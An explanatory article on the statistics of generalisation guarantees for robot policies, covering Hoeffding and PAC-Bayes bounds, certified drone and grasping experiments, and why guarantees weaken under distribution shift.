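# Why robot policies rarely come with guarantees for environments unlike those they were trained in

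## What a generalisation guarantee says and what it assumes

A robot policy is the program, today usually a neural network, that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. Engineers train it on examples, such as recorded demonstrations or practice runs in a simulator, and then use it in new places. A generalisation guarantee is a proven limit on how often the policy fails in those places, stated with a confidence level and a list of assumptions. Researchers have computed such guarantees for drones and robot arms, including some whose policies are neural networks. The proofs normally assume that the new places come from the same source as the training places. A company that sells robots to households or sends driverless cars into a new city can rarely show that this assumption holds, and if it is false, the proven limit may not hold.

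The example here is a robot arm that clears tables after meals, and the definitions follow *PAC-Bayes Control* (2020) by Majumdar, Farid and Sonar. An environment is everything outside the robot that stays fixed for one attempt, including the table, the dishes and where they stand, and the lamp overhead. In the paper, an environment can be an obstacle field, a gust of wind or an object to grasp. A rollout is one complete attempt in one environment, and it is graded by a cost between 0 and 1. For the table-clearing arm, the cost is 0 if it clears the table and 1 if it leaves something behind or breaks something, so the average cost is the failure rate.

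The training distribution is whatever process supplied the training environments, even if nobody can write it down. If the arm's makers advertised for volunteers in one town and visited forty homes, their training distribution is "homes in that town whose owners answer advertisements", with whatever biases that selection introduces. The test distribution is the source of the environments where buyers use the arm. A difference between the two is a distribution shift, and an environment from a source other than the training distribution is out-of-distribution, or OOD.

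Write $D$ for the training distribution, $\pi$ for the policy and $C(\pi;E)$ for its cost in environment $E$. The quantity of interest is the expected cost,

$$C_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{E\sim D}\,[\,C(\pi;E)\,],$$

which for the table-clearing arm is the failure rate over all the homes that $D$ could supply. Majumdar and colleagues assume that $D$ exists, that nobody knows it, and that the training environments are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each one is a separate draw from the same source.

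### Why ten kitchens are ten samples

At ten camera frames a second, a three-minute rollout yields 1,800 frames, so a million frames come from about 550 rollouts. The frames within a rollout are not independent samples, because they all show the same table under the same lamp and each depends on what the arm did a moment earlier. In the formulation of Majumdar and colleagues, the environment includes every source of chance, even the robot's starting position, so the policy and the environment together determine the whole rollout. Each sampled environment therefore gives only one measurement of the policy's performance, however many frames the robot records.

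Repeated attempts in the same kitchens at most partly reduce the error in a measured failure rate. Suppose that the arm's depth camera cannot see glass and that half of all kitchens have a glass table, so the arm always fails in half of the kitchens and always succeeds in the rest. A test in ten kitchens might include three glass tables, or seven. The standard error of the measured failure rate is $\sqrt{0.25/10}$, about 16 percentage points, whether the arm makes one attempt per kitchen or a thousand. Real kitchens differ less starkly, and repeated attempts do remove some noise, such as that from a cup that slips one time in five, but they don't remove the error that comes from testing in only ten kitchens.

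The same arithmetic applies to objects. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for multi-fingered robot hands, counts each object, rather than each attempt, as one sample when assessing claims about unseen objects. Testing 20 new objects five times each gives 100 trials but estimates the success rate only to within about 20 percentage points either way. Estimating it to within 10 points takes about 93 objects. Half of the surveyed papers that test on unseen objects use ten or fewer.

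### The plainest guarantee

Take a policy that is finished, so that nobody will adjust it again. Draw $N$ fresh environments from $D$, run the policy once in each, and call the average cost $\hat C_N$. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance that this average is too rosy by a margin $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$\Pr\big[\,C_D(\pi) \ge \hat C_N + \varepsilon\,\big] \le e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

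Set the right-hand side equal to the risk $\delta$ that one is willing to run, and the number of environments follows:

$$N = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 99% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.01 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 4.6, so a margin of 5 points requires about 920 environments. If the arm fails in 4% of 920 homes, its makers can state with 99% confidence that its true failure rate over $D$ is below 9%. A margin of 1 point requires about 23,000 homes, because a margin five times smaller requires 25 times as many. These counts cover only the error that matters for safety, a true failure rate above the measured one. Bounding the error in both directions requires about 1,060 homes for the 5-point margin and 26,500 for the 1-point margin.

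For ten kitchens, the same formula gives a margin of 48 percentage points. Treating the million frames as independent would shrink the margin to 0.15 points, but that figure would be meaningless because the frames are not independent.

The failure rate is the probability that the robot fails in the next home, while the 99% describes how reliable the test is. If a team repeated the whole exercise many times, with a new draw of 920 homes each time, it would be misled in at most 1% of the repetitions. It can't know whether the one test it ran was misleading.

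Hoeffding's inequality holds for any policy, however large the network or complicated the physics, because it uses only the outcomes of the trials. But it requires more trials than necessary when failures are rare, as they should be for a machine that works near people. A direct calculation needs fewer. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To show at 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 100, one needs $0.99^n \le 0.05$, which takes 299 trials without a failure. A test plan that allows one failure needs 473. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free trials needed is three divided by the failure rate, so showing that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

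At ten homes a day, 30,000 trials take more than eight years. The policy can't change during that time, because trials of the old policy don't count as evidence for an updated one. In a simulator, 30,000 rollouts are easy to run, but $D$ is then the distribution of kitchens the simulator generates, which doesn't include real ones.

The guarantee also depends on the network being finished before it is tested. Suppose the makers run twenty versions of the network in the same 920 homes and ship the one with the best score. That version may have won partly by luck, so the margin of 5 points no longer holds at 99% confidence. Accounting for all twenty versions raises the number of homes needed to only about 1,520. But training searches among an enormous number of possible networks and keeps what scores well on the training environments, so the makers cannot simply put the training score into the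 formula.

### A guarantee and a good test score

Published tests of robot policies are much smaller than these counts. In Abuelsamen's survey, 39 papers state how many real-robot trials they ran for each success rate, most commonly ten. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, gives 95% intervals for every possible result of ten trials. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, and five out of ten with anything from 24% to 76%. Doubling the trials reduces this uncertainty only somewhat. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, puts the lower limit for twenty successes out of twenty at 83.2%. It gives about 356 as the number of trials of each policy needed to tell a 60% policy from a 70% policy.

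More trials would narrow the intervals, but the intervals are valid only if the trials are drawn independently from the same distribution. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or follow one another without a break. A laboratory that tests its arm fifty times on one table gets a precise estimate of the arm's performance on that table, which may not hold for other tables.

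A robot policy's success rate depends on the choice of test environments, as one of the more careful evaluations to date shows. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at the Toyota Research Institute, compared policies for a two-armed robot on jobs such as setting a breakfast table and slicing an apple. The team ran 50 real rollouts per task, policy and condition, did not tell the evaluators which policy was running, and used an image overlay to match the starting scenes. It stated that its statistics assume i.i.d. trials. It also warned that absolute success rates change with the difficulty of the task, which depends on factors such as the range of starting scenes. A claim such as "this policy succeeds 80% of the time" is therefore incomplete unless it includes where the scenes came from.

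The team also tested the policies under distribution shift, with unfamiliar objects, added clutter, or a robot station that had supplied no task-specific training data. Success fell on most tasks. The results are useful for comparing policies, which was the team's aim, and they are a fair sign that broad prior training makes a policy more robust. They do not give a general success rate under distribution shift, because a different choice of shifts would have produced different numbers. The team picked shifts that were easy to set up and avoided kinds under which most attempts would fail, since those would have made it hard to tell which policy was better.

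A good score therefore supports a guarantee only if the policy was chosen without looking at the test environments, those environments were drawn independently, the deployment environments are drawn from the same source, and the guarantee includes a confidence level. Under these conditions, even a mediocre score supports a guarantee, though only of mediocre performance.

### On average, or in each home

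All the limits so far concern an average over environments. A failure rate of 5% could mean that an arm drops something at one meal in twenty in every home, or that it works perfectly in nineteen homes and fails at every meal in the twentieth, perhaps because that home has a glass table. In the second case, the family with the glass table has a useless or dangerous robot.

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) points out that a policy trained by imitating demonstrations can perform well on average and still have an unacceptable tail of very poor results. It therefore bounds the whole distribution of performance instead of the mean alone. A buyer can then see how common the homes are where the robot performs badly, but still not whether theirs is one of them.

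A guarantee for each environment would limit $C(\pi;E)$ for every $E$ that the robot might meet. One way to get such a guarantee is to test in the particular home. There, 299 rollouts without a failure would support the 1-in-100 claim, as long as the family's dishes and habits stay roughly the same. Engineers can also try to prove a limit from a model of the robot and its surroundings, which requires a description of what the surroundings may contain. Majumdar and colleagues consider such a proof unrealistic for environments as varied as real ones, so they bound the average instead.

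### Two worlds with the same training data

The discussion so far has assumed that the new homes come from $D$. Without that assumption or another in its place, no useful guarantee is possible. This limit is not due to the weaknesses of current networks.

Benjamin Plaut, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of a robot that makes coffee. In training, the work surface held only mugs and ingredients. On the first day of deployment, there is also a vase on it. Breaking the vase might be bad, fine, or even what the owner would like. All three possibilities are consistent with the robot's training, because no vase ever appeared there.

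The example can be turned into a proof. Imagine two worlds that are identical except when a vase stands in front of the coffee machine. In world A the vase is an heirloom, and the robot fails if it knocks the vase aside. In world B the vase is rubbish and the owner wants coffee, so the robot fails if it waits. The training data contain only tidy surfaces, so they are the same in both worlds, and training produces the same policy. Suppose this policy is tested only on surfaces with a vase, and let $q$ be the probability that it knocks the vase aside. Its failure rate is $q$ in world A and $1-q$ in world B, so it is at least 50% in one of them. Any upper limit on the failure rate derived from the training data alone must hold in both worlds, so it cannot be below 50%, which a coin toss would achieve. With ten possible actions, and ten worlds in each of which a different one is right, the limit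 cannot be below 90%. Training on more tidy surfaces would not change this, because they look the same in every world.

Adding vases to the training set would solve the problem for vases. But Plaut argues that nobody can cover every situation this way, and that the world keeps producing situations that did not exist during training.

A better reply is that robots no longer start from nothing. Many recent policies build on models trained on huge collections of text and images, which contain plenty of evidence that people care about their vases. This helps a good deal in practice. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) reports that performance on new distributions often improves most when developers train larger models on larger and more varied data and build in what they know about the domain. But the two-worlds argument is about what anyone can prove, not about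 whether such a robot will break the vase. A proof would now need the further premise that the owner's wishes resemble those in the text and images. That premise is plausible for most homes, but it has no known failure rate.

The argument also depends on the change being unrestricted. If at least 95 in every 100 deployment kitchens come from $D$ and the rest may be anything, the failure rate can exceed the old one by at most 5 points, because the policy can do no worse than fail every time in the remaining kitchens. *A System-Level View* describes research on distributional robustness that takes a similar approach, fixing a set of permitted shifts and optimising the worst case within it. Someone then has to establish that deployment stays within that set, and the training data contain no information about whether it will.

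*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a list of open research problems, gave the earlier example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The designers in that example know that breakage is bad, but it is hard to list everything else that the robot should leave alone. The paper treats distribution shift as a separate problem, which is how to ensure that the robot "recognizes, and behaves robustly" in an environment unlike its training environment. The coffee robot cannot work out from its training what to do about the vase, but it might still recognise that the environment is unfamiliar. A failure detector is a program that watches a running policy and raises an alarm when it expects or sees a failure. The fallback is the action that follows the alarm, such as stopping, hovering or calling a person.

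### What stays hidden even without a shift

The guarantees hold again if we assume that new environments come from $D$, but this assumption does not make the policies good. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) found that reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from rewards, faces an obstacle even when training and test environments come from the same source.

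Their example is a robotic zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the habitat windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or use a hand-drawn map, which identifies the right enclosure unambiguously if the robot reads it correctly. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training for the highest reward teaches it to use the map. In new zoos it will misread some maps. If it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, peeking would have been the better policy, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

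The map contains all the information there is, so on paper nothing about the task is hidden. But many rules for reading maps fit the training zoos, and they disagree about new ones. Ghosh (2021), in *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, a plain-language account of the same work, describes this as a set of environments that are all consistent with the training data, with no indication of which is the true one. The paper makes the idea exact. Start from a prior probability over possible worlds $M$, and update it on the training data. Then imagine a game in which each round secretly picks one of the remaining worlds and puts the agent into it. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's expected performance in this game equals its expected performance at test time,

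$$J_{\text{game}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M}\,[\,J_M(\pi) \mid \text{training data}\,],$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is the reward that the policy earns in world $M$. They call the game an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observed Markov decision process, is the standard model of a task in which the agent sees only part of what matters, and here the hidden part is the identity of the world.

The best policy in such a game differs from the one ordinary training produces. In a second example, an agent must name the object in a picture and may keep guessing, but loses one point for each wrong guess. Since each training picture has one correct label, ordinary training yields a policy that always gives the same answer to the same picture. If it misreads a new picture, it repeats its wrong answer until time runs out. It would score much better by trying the likely labels in turn, starting with the most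 likely. The table-clearing arm can fail in the same way, repeatedly closing its gripper where it wrongly locates the rim of a glass. A policy with some memory of the last attempt would try a little to the left.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on Procgen, a set of video games with program-generated levels, using 200 levels for training. Their method trains four policies on overlapping subsets of the levels and penalises disagreement between them. It did better on new levels than a standard algorithm in three of four games and equalled it in the fourth. When the standard algorithm trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, its score on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from. The tests used video games rather than robots, and the exact result needs a prior that correctly describes the possible worlds, which nobody has for kitchens. But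 the mechanism requires only that there are few training environments and that several accounts of the world fit them.

Hoeffding's inequality still applies to the map-reading zookeeper. Testing the finished robot in 920 new zoos will give a reliable estimate of its performance, which may be poor. A perfect record in the training zoos does not imply a good record elsewhere, because training selected the policy for exactly that record. PAC-Bayes bounds, which Majumdar and colleagues brought to robotics, make it valid to generalise from the training record by adding a penalty for how far training moved the policy from a choice fixed in advance.

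## A drone and a robot arm with certified success rates

The name PAC-Bayes combines "probably approximately correct", the standard term for a guarantee with a stated confidence and margin, with the prior and posterior of Bayesian statistics. The bounds come from the theory of supervised learning, where programs learn from labelled examples, such as pictures tagged with what they show. Anirudha Majumdar and Max Goldstein brought them to robotics in 2018, and Majumdar and colleagues extended the work in 2020 with a grasping arm and flights of a real drone. As far as they knew, nobody had tried before to give generalisation guarantees for learned policies that read depth images and control machines with complicated physics.

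### Treating a rollout as a label

An image classifier turns a picture into a label, and a loss records whether the label is wrong. Similarly, a policy turns an environment, defined to include every source of chance, into a single rollout with a cost. A theorem that bounds a classifier's average loss on new pictures therefore also bounds a policy's average cost in new environments, provided the environments are i.i.d., as the pictures must be.

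The designers must be able to measure how each candidate policy performs in each training environment, but they need no other knowledge of the physics, the sensors or the shape of the obstacles. For a drone, they need a simulator, because the real machine would crash too often. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that an arm could practise grasping on real hardware, since a failed grasp does little harm.

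### The bound, term by term

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a lottery over policies. Before looking at any training environment, the designers fix a prior $P_0$, which gives every candidate policy a probability. After training they have a posterior $P$, a new set of probabilities, and the robot draws its policy from $P$. The posterior does not have to follow from the prior by Bayes' rule, and the prior does not have to be correct in any sense. With $N$ training environments, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

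$$C_D(P) \le C_S(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The left side is the expected cost in new environments, averaged over the policies that the robot might draw. $C_S(P)$ is the same average over the training environments, and the designers can measure it. The KL divergence measures how far training moved the distribution $P$ from the prior $P_0$. For a finite list of policies, it is the sum of $P\ln(P/P_0)$ over the list.

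One of the experiments has 50 candidate policies with equal prior probabilities. If training puts all the probability on one of them, the KL divergence is $\ln 50$, or about 3.9. If it spreads the probability evenly over ten, the divergence is $\ln 5$, or about 1.6, and if it leaves the prior unchanged, the divergence is zero. The other logarithm, which accounts for the confidence level, is about 8.8 for 1,000 environments and 99% confidence. A single policy chosen from the 50 therefore has a margin of about 8 percentage points above its training failure rate. The margin would be 24 points with 100 environments and 2.6 points with 10,000.

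The KL term corrects for choosing among candidate policies, just as adding $\ln 20$, about 3, to $\ln(1/\delta)$ corrects for shipping the best of twenty table-clearing networks. PAC-Bayes uses the candidates' prior probabilities instead of their number, so a policy that the designers rated as likely in advance needs a smaller correction than an unlikely one. This also works for infinite families, such as all possible weights of a neural network, where counting candidates is useless.

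The published figures use a tighter version of the inequality, which accounts for averages near zero varying less. With a training failure rate of 8%, 1,000 environments and a single policy chosen from 50, the formula above gives a limit of 16% and the tighter version gives 13%.

### Training on the bound itself

Ordinary training lowers only $C_S$. Majumdar and colleagues minimise the whole right-hand side, so a change to the policy has to reduce the training failures by more than it adds to the penalty. For a finite list of policies, they run every policy in every training environment, record the costs in a table, and compute the probabilities by convex optimisation, which can reliably find the best solution.

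For policies with continuous weights, the prior and the posterior are bell curves over each weight, and training adjusts the curves' centers and widths by gradient descent. A collision either happens or doesn't, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so training uses a smooth substitute, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. The final certificate still uses actual collisions. It requires the collision rate in the training environments, averaged over the posterior, which the researchers estimate by sampling many policies and adding a small allowance for estimation error.

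The penalty is smallest when many good policies lie close together, because the posterior can then stay broad. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes PAC-Bayes as most valuable when the family of policies is large and its good members cluster together.

### The obstacle course

The first test uses a simulated ground vehicle that drives at 2.5 metres per second into a walled area containing 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. A depth sensor measures the distance to the nearest surface along each of 20 rays. The policy turns the vehicle away from nearby surfaces, and how sharply it turns depends on a weight for each ray. Two numbers determine all the weights, and the 50 candidate policies differ in these numbers. A rollout lasts five seconds and fails if the vehicle hits an obstacle. The certified limits below hold with 99% confidence, and the researchers measured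 the failure rates in 100,000 new environments.

| Training environments | Certified limit on the failure rate | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The measured failure rate hardly changes, because a hundred environments were enough to find a good policy. The other 9,900 were mainly useful for proving that it was good.

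A more flexible family of policies instead lowered the certified success rate. When Majumdar and colleagues let training adjust ten weights freely, again with 100 environments, the certified rate fell from 82.2% to 77.6%, although the measured rate rose from 91.3% to 92.5%.

The i.i.d. assumption is true here because a random-number generator placed the cylinders. The researchers defined the training distribution and could sample it at will, although the proof treats it as unknown. Each simulated run took about a hundredth of a second, so testing 50 policies in 10,000 environments would take under an hour and a half, even run one after another. With such a generator, a certificate doesn't require PAC-Bayes. The 100,000 fresh environments used as a check already determine the failure rate to within half a percentage point at 99% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. PAC-Bayes is useful when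 environments are too scarce to set any aside for a final test, and the obstacle course shows that the bound is reasonably tight in a case where it can be checked.

### Two thousand objects to grasp

In the grasping test, a simulated arm uses a depth camera to view an object on a table, chooses a position and angle for its gripper, and tries to lift the object more than two centimetres. The objects come from ShapeNet, a database of more than 50,000 digital shapes. Most of the network is a standard image network already trained on photographs, whose weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only the last three layers, starting from a prior that favours grasps near the object's centre.

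With 2,000 training objects, the certificate guarantees an average success rate of at least 70.6%. On 1,000 other objects from the database, the arm succeeded 82.0% of the time. The same network with ordinary training reached about 78%, so the penalty improved the policy as well as certifying it. Part of the gap between 70.6% and 82.0% comes from using only 1,000 policies to estimate the average over the lottery. If the training failure rate was near 18%, the allowance for that estimate alone adds about five points to the gap. The researchers expected more draws to tighten the bound.

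The assumption again holds by construction because the training objects are a random selection from one database. The certificate therefore covers ShapeNet shapes scaled to a graspable size, given a random mass between 50 and 150 grams, and dropped roughly upright onto a simulated table. The objects in a real kitchen come from another source, and some are soft, wet or made of glass. To find a good grasp for each training object, the researchers also simulated 750 attempts, or 1.5 million across all objects, which would be hard to do on hardware.

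### The drone in the netted hall

The drone was a 75-gram Parrot Swing. Majumdar and colleagues measured how it responds to steering commands, built a simulator from the measurements, and chose among 100 steering policies using 1,000 simulated obstacle courses. The certificate guarantees an 88.6% success rate on new courses with 99% confidence. They then flew the drone in a netted area of 7 by 18 metres with large cylindrical obstacles, and it succeeded in 18 of 20 flights.

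The Swing has no sensor that can detect obstacles, so a motion-tracking system followed the drone and the cylinders, and a computer on the ground calculated what a 40-ray depth sensor on the drone would have measured. The policy was therefore never exposed to glare, a thin branch or a pane of glass. The drone flew at a fixed speed and height for five seconds at a time, and never in wind.

The 88.6% figure is proven for the simulated courses. The proof does not cover the flights in a real hall, because the air, motors and radio link there differ at least slightly from the model. The 18 successes in 20 flights suggest that the simulator was good enough for this hall, but the evidence is weak, since the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 68% to 99%. Majumdar and colleagues also derived a version of the bound for test environments from a different source, but the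 drone's certificate does not use it. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) continues the work on such bounds.

### How much learning a certificate can pay for

These proofs depended on environments that were easy to produce and on training that stayed close to the prior. With 1,000 environments and 99% confidence, a margin of 10 points allows a KL divergence of about 11. That is enough to pick one of roughly 77,000 equally likely policies, so a list of 50 or 100 fits easily. When the distributions over weights are bell curves, shifting one weight by one standard deviation of its prior adds 0.5 to the divergence, so the same margin allows 22 weights to shift by that much.

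A large network can get a strong guarantee only if training barely changes its weights. The three trained layers of the grasping network take 25,088 inputs from the fixed part, so they contain at least that many weights. Shifting each weight by one standard deviation would add more than 12,000 to the divergence from the prior, but the certified success rate of 70.6% implies a total divergence of at most about 600. Most of the arm's ability must therefore have come from the pretrained image network and the prior's preference for the middle of the object.

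The strength of the guarantee therefore depends mostly on the prior. Designers rarely know in advance which network weights will be good, but they may know roughly what the environments will look like. Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021) turned that knowledge into a prior in *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning*.

### A generator as the prior

Their method starts with a generative model, a program that produces artificial environments. For a robot that has to pick up mugs, it might produce hollow cylinders. The researchers generate 50 sets of 50 artificial environments and train one policy on each set. The prior gives each of the 50 policies the same probability. They set this prior before using any environments from the actual training distribution, which they call the real-world ones. They then use those environments to adjust the 50 probabilities by minimising the bound.

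The penalty depends only on the choice among the 50 sets. It is at most $\ln 50$ however large the networks are, because each set completely determines its policy and going from sets to policies cannot increase the KL divergence. Most of the learning happens on artificial data before the proof begins, so it adds nothing to the penalty.

The first test was a simulated drone that flies through a tunnel of cylinders using a depth camera and a network with about 14,000 weights. The generative model gave a bound on the drone's expected cost of 20.9% with 980 environments and 16.8% with 4,480. An earlier method by Veer and Majumdar, which uses part of the data to build a prior, gave 29.8% and 21.5%, so the generative model's bound with 980 environments was slightly better than the older method's with 4,480. The measured cost also fell, from between 18% and 20% to about 14%.

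These percentages refer to the share of twelve manoeuvres that the drone fails to complete before a collision, not to how often it crashes. A crash during the last manoeuvre counts as only a twelfth. Agarwal and colleagues describe the 16.8% as a limit on the share of courses that the drone fails to get through, but that share could be higher.

For the mug test, the generator made hollow cylinders, and the other data were 500 mugs from ShapeNet. Training adjusted only a distribution over ten extra inputs to a fixed network. The certified success rate was 94.6%, compared with 93% for an earlier method using the same mugs. (The paper prints the risk $\delta$ for this result as 0.99, presumably a misprint for 0.01, the value in the drone test.) A real arm then lifted mugs in 29 of 30 attempts, though with only ten different mugs.

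The certificate is valid even if the generator is inaccurate, because the theorem holds for any prior that the designers fix before they look at the training environments. Suppose the generator produced only empty tunnels. All 50 policies would learn to fly straight ahead and would crash on most of the real courses, so the bound would be valid but useless, at close to 100%. Agarwal and colleagues tried generators with between 10 and 30 obstacles, while the real courses always had 23. The bounds generally became tighter as the number rose, even past 23, so training on overcrowded courses apparently produced better policies than training on accurate ones.

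In the Parrot experiment, by contrast, the simulator supplied the training distribution. If such a simulator is wrong, the certificate holds only for the simulated environments, whereas a wrong prior only makes the guarantee looser, provided that the other environments really come from the place where the robot will work. In both of Agarwal and colleagues' tests, the "real-world" environments behind the certificate were also simulated, not based on scans of real buildings or mugs collected from kitchens.

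### Certificates since then, and the larger policies

The original bound averages over a lottery of policies, but a buyer usually gets one robot with one policy. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues, 2025) bounds the cost of a single controller drawn from the lottery by replacing the KL divergence with the logarithm of $P/P_0$ for that controller. The 99% then covers bad luck in the draw as well as in the data. The paper also restricts the lottery to controllers that keep the machine stable. On a simple simulated system, the true costs of the sampled controllers stayed below the computed limits. The method needs a known model of the machine, and its i.i.d. samples are sequences of disturbances, such as noise, rather than homes or objects.

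As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a certificate of this kind for the success rate of a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues (2026) came closest in *PAC-DP*. They worked with diffusion policies, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce a sequence of robot actions. Adding a PAC-Bayes penalty to the training raised the success rate on a hard simulated task, hanging up a tool, from about 40% to 74%.

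But the method improves training without certifying a success rate, because the bound limits the error in removing noise rather than the failure rate. On two of the six tasks, that error fell but so did the success rate, in one case from 76% to 70%. The theorem also requires multiplying the KL divergence by a factor of one, but Yeganegi and colleagues used factors between one ten-thousandth and one millionth because larger ones made the policies worse on most of the tasks. Their policies received object positions directly, and extending the method to camera images is future work.

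The samples in their bound are short sequences of actions, many from the same demonstration, so they are not independent. In *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general problem with robot data that larger datasets do not solve. They propose steering the robot so that the places it visits resemble independent samples. This may help the robot learn about one environment, but it does not increase the number of environments.

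Even a large model can have a useful bound. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) obtains bounds for large language models by compressing the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. The prior favours changes with a short description, so the penalty grows with the length of the description rather than the size of the network. The same approach might work for a VLA, but it would still need many environments. If the change compresses to 1,000 bits, the size of 125 characters of text, guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 10% requires about 6,700 training environments, even if the policy fails in none of them. For a household robot, that would mean training in thousands of real homes, which are harder to obtain than the computer-marked mathematics problems a language model can practise on.

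Other recent guarantees for large or camera-based policies cover something other than success rates. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) certifies a rule for when a VLA should decline to act, but its tests did not include a real robot. *Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026) calculates a limit on how far a simulated racing drone can stray from its path. The method fails for the policy that uses camera images. For the policy that receives the drone's exact state, the rigorous limit is too wide to guarantee that the drone will pass through any of the gates. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) derives a limit for VLAs whose camera images an attacker has altered, but on current models it is far too loose to predict performance.

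The simplest way to certify a VLA is to finish training it and then test it, since Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on the size of the network. *CORE-RL* (2026) tests finished policies this way without access to their inner workings, using 10,000 rollouts for each combination of policy and disturbance. By the inequality, that many independent trials give a margin of 1.5 points at 99% confidence. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) tries to reduce the number of real trials by combining a few of them with many simulated ones, but the real environments must still be i.i.d. samples from the place of use. Published tests of VLAs are far smaller, and most use 25 rollouts or fewer per condition and report no confidence interval, according to *PhAIL* (2026). Even if all 25 rollouts were in different, independently drawn homes and all succeeded, they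 would certify a success rate of only 83% at 99% confidence, and only for homes from the same source.

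## The same certificate when the obstacles change

Majumdar and colleagues tried their bound for a different test distribution on the simulated ground vehicle. The vehicle again drives among cylinders, but now all the cylinders on a course have the same radius, between 0.10 and 1.10 metres. Thin cylinders are more common in the training courses, where the average radius is about 0.49 metres. In the test courses every radius in the range is equally likely, so the average is 0.60 metres. The difference of 0.11 metres is 41% of the vehicle's radius, and nothing else about the courses changes.

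The bound depends on how much the two sources differ. Majumdar and colleagues measure this with the KL divergence again, this time between distributions of environments instead of policies. If $D$ is the training distribution and $D'$ is the test distribution, the divergence is the sum of $D'\ln(D'/D)$ over all kinds of environment. The logarithm is positive for kinds that are more common in deployment than in training and negative for kinds that are rarer.

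If 10% of the training kitchens and 24% of the deployment kitchens have a glass table, and the kitchens are otherwise alike, the divergence is $0.24\ln 2.4 + 0.76\ln(0.76/0.90)$, or about 0.082. The shift from thin to thicker cylinders has almost the same divergence, 0.0819. Majumdar and colleagues use this value as the cap $B$, and their guarantee holds for every test distribution whose divergence from the training distribution is at most $B$, whether or not it involves thicker cylinders.

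### From the cap to a limit on failures

The calculation starts from the ordinary bound, which limits the failure rate $c$ on the training distribution. The cap then limits how far the failure rate $c'$ on the test distribution can be from $c$. Sorting environments into those where the vehicle crashes and those where it doesn't throws information away, and throwing information away never increases a KL divergence. The two failure rates must therefore satisfy

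$$c'\ln\frac{c'}{c} + (1-c')\ln\frac{1-c'}{1-c} \le B,$$

and the certified limit is the largest $c'$ that does. In the worst case, deployment contains the same environments as training, but those in which the policy fails are all more common by the same factor.

During training, Majumdar and colleagues minimise a looser formula, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, in which the cap is simply added to a term that depends on the policy:

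$$C_{D'}(P) \le B + \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{C}\big].$$

The average on the right is over training environments and over policies drawn from $P$. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound limits it once the exponentiated cost is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

| Training environments | Robust limit, any shift within the cap | Measured failures, thicker cylinders | Ordinary limit, training distribution | Measured failures, training distribution |
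|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 27.6% | 8.1% | 10.7% | 5.7% |
| 1,000 | 23.8% | 8.0% | 8.9% | 5.4% |
| 5,000 | 19.7% | 8.2% | 7.0% | 5.4% |
| 10,000 | 18.5% | 8.0% | 6.6% | 5.6% |

The ordinary limit of 6.6% would almost certainly be false on courses with the thicker cylinders, because even policies trained on those courses crash about 8% of the time.

After training on 10,000 thin-cylinder courses, the robust policy crashed on 8.0% of courses with thicker cylinders, while a policy trained on 10,000 thicker-cylinder courses crashed on 8.3%. The shift hardly affected how well the vehicle drove, but it greatly weakened the guarantee. With 10,000 samples from the test distribution, the ordinary bound is 9.6%. With the same number of samples from the training distribution and a known cap, the robust bound is 18.5%.

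### The worst case by hand

More training data would not close this gap, because even if unlimited data gave us $c$ exactly, the constraint would still allow a much higher $c'$. For a policy that fails in 5.4% of training environments, setting $c' = 0.166$ in the formula gives $0.186 - 0.105 = 0.081$. This is just within the cap of 0.082, so nobody can guarantee a failure rate below about 17%. The table repeats this calculation for other failure rates and caps. Majumdar and colleagues did not publish these values.

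| Failure rate in training | Best promise, cap 0.082 | Cap 0.5 | Cap 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 17% | 39% | 57% |
| 1% | 7.2% | 22% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 13% | 22% |
| 0.01% | 1.9% | 8.6% | 16% |

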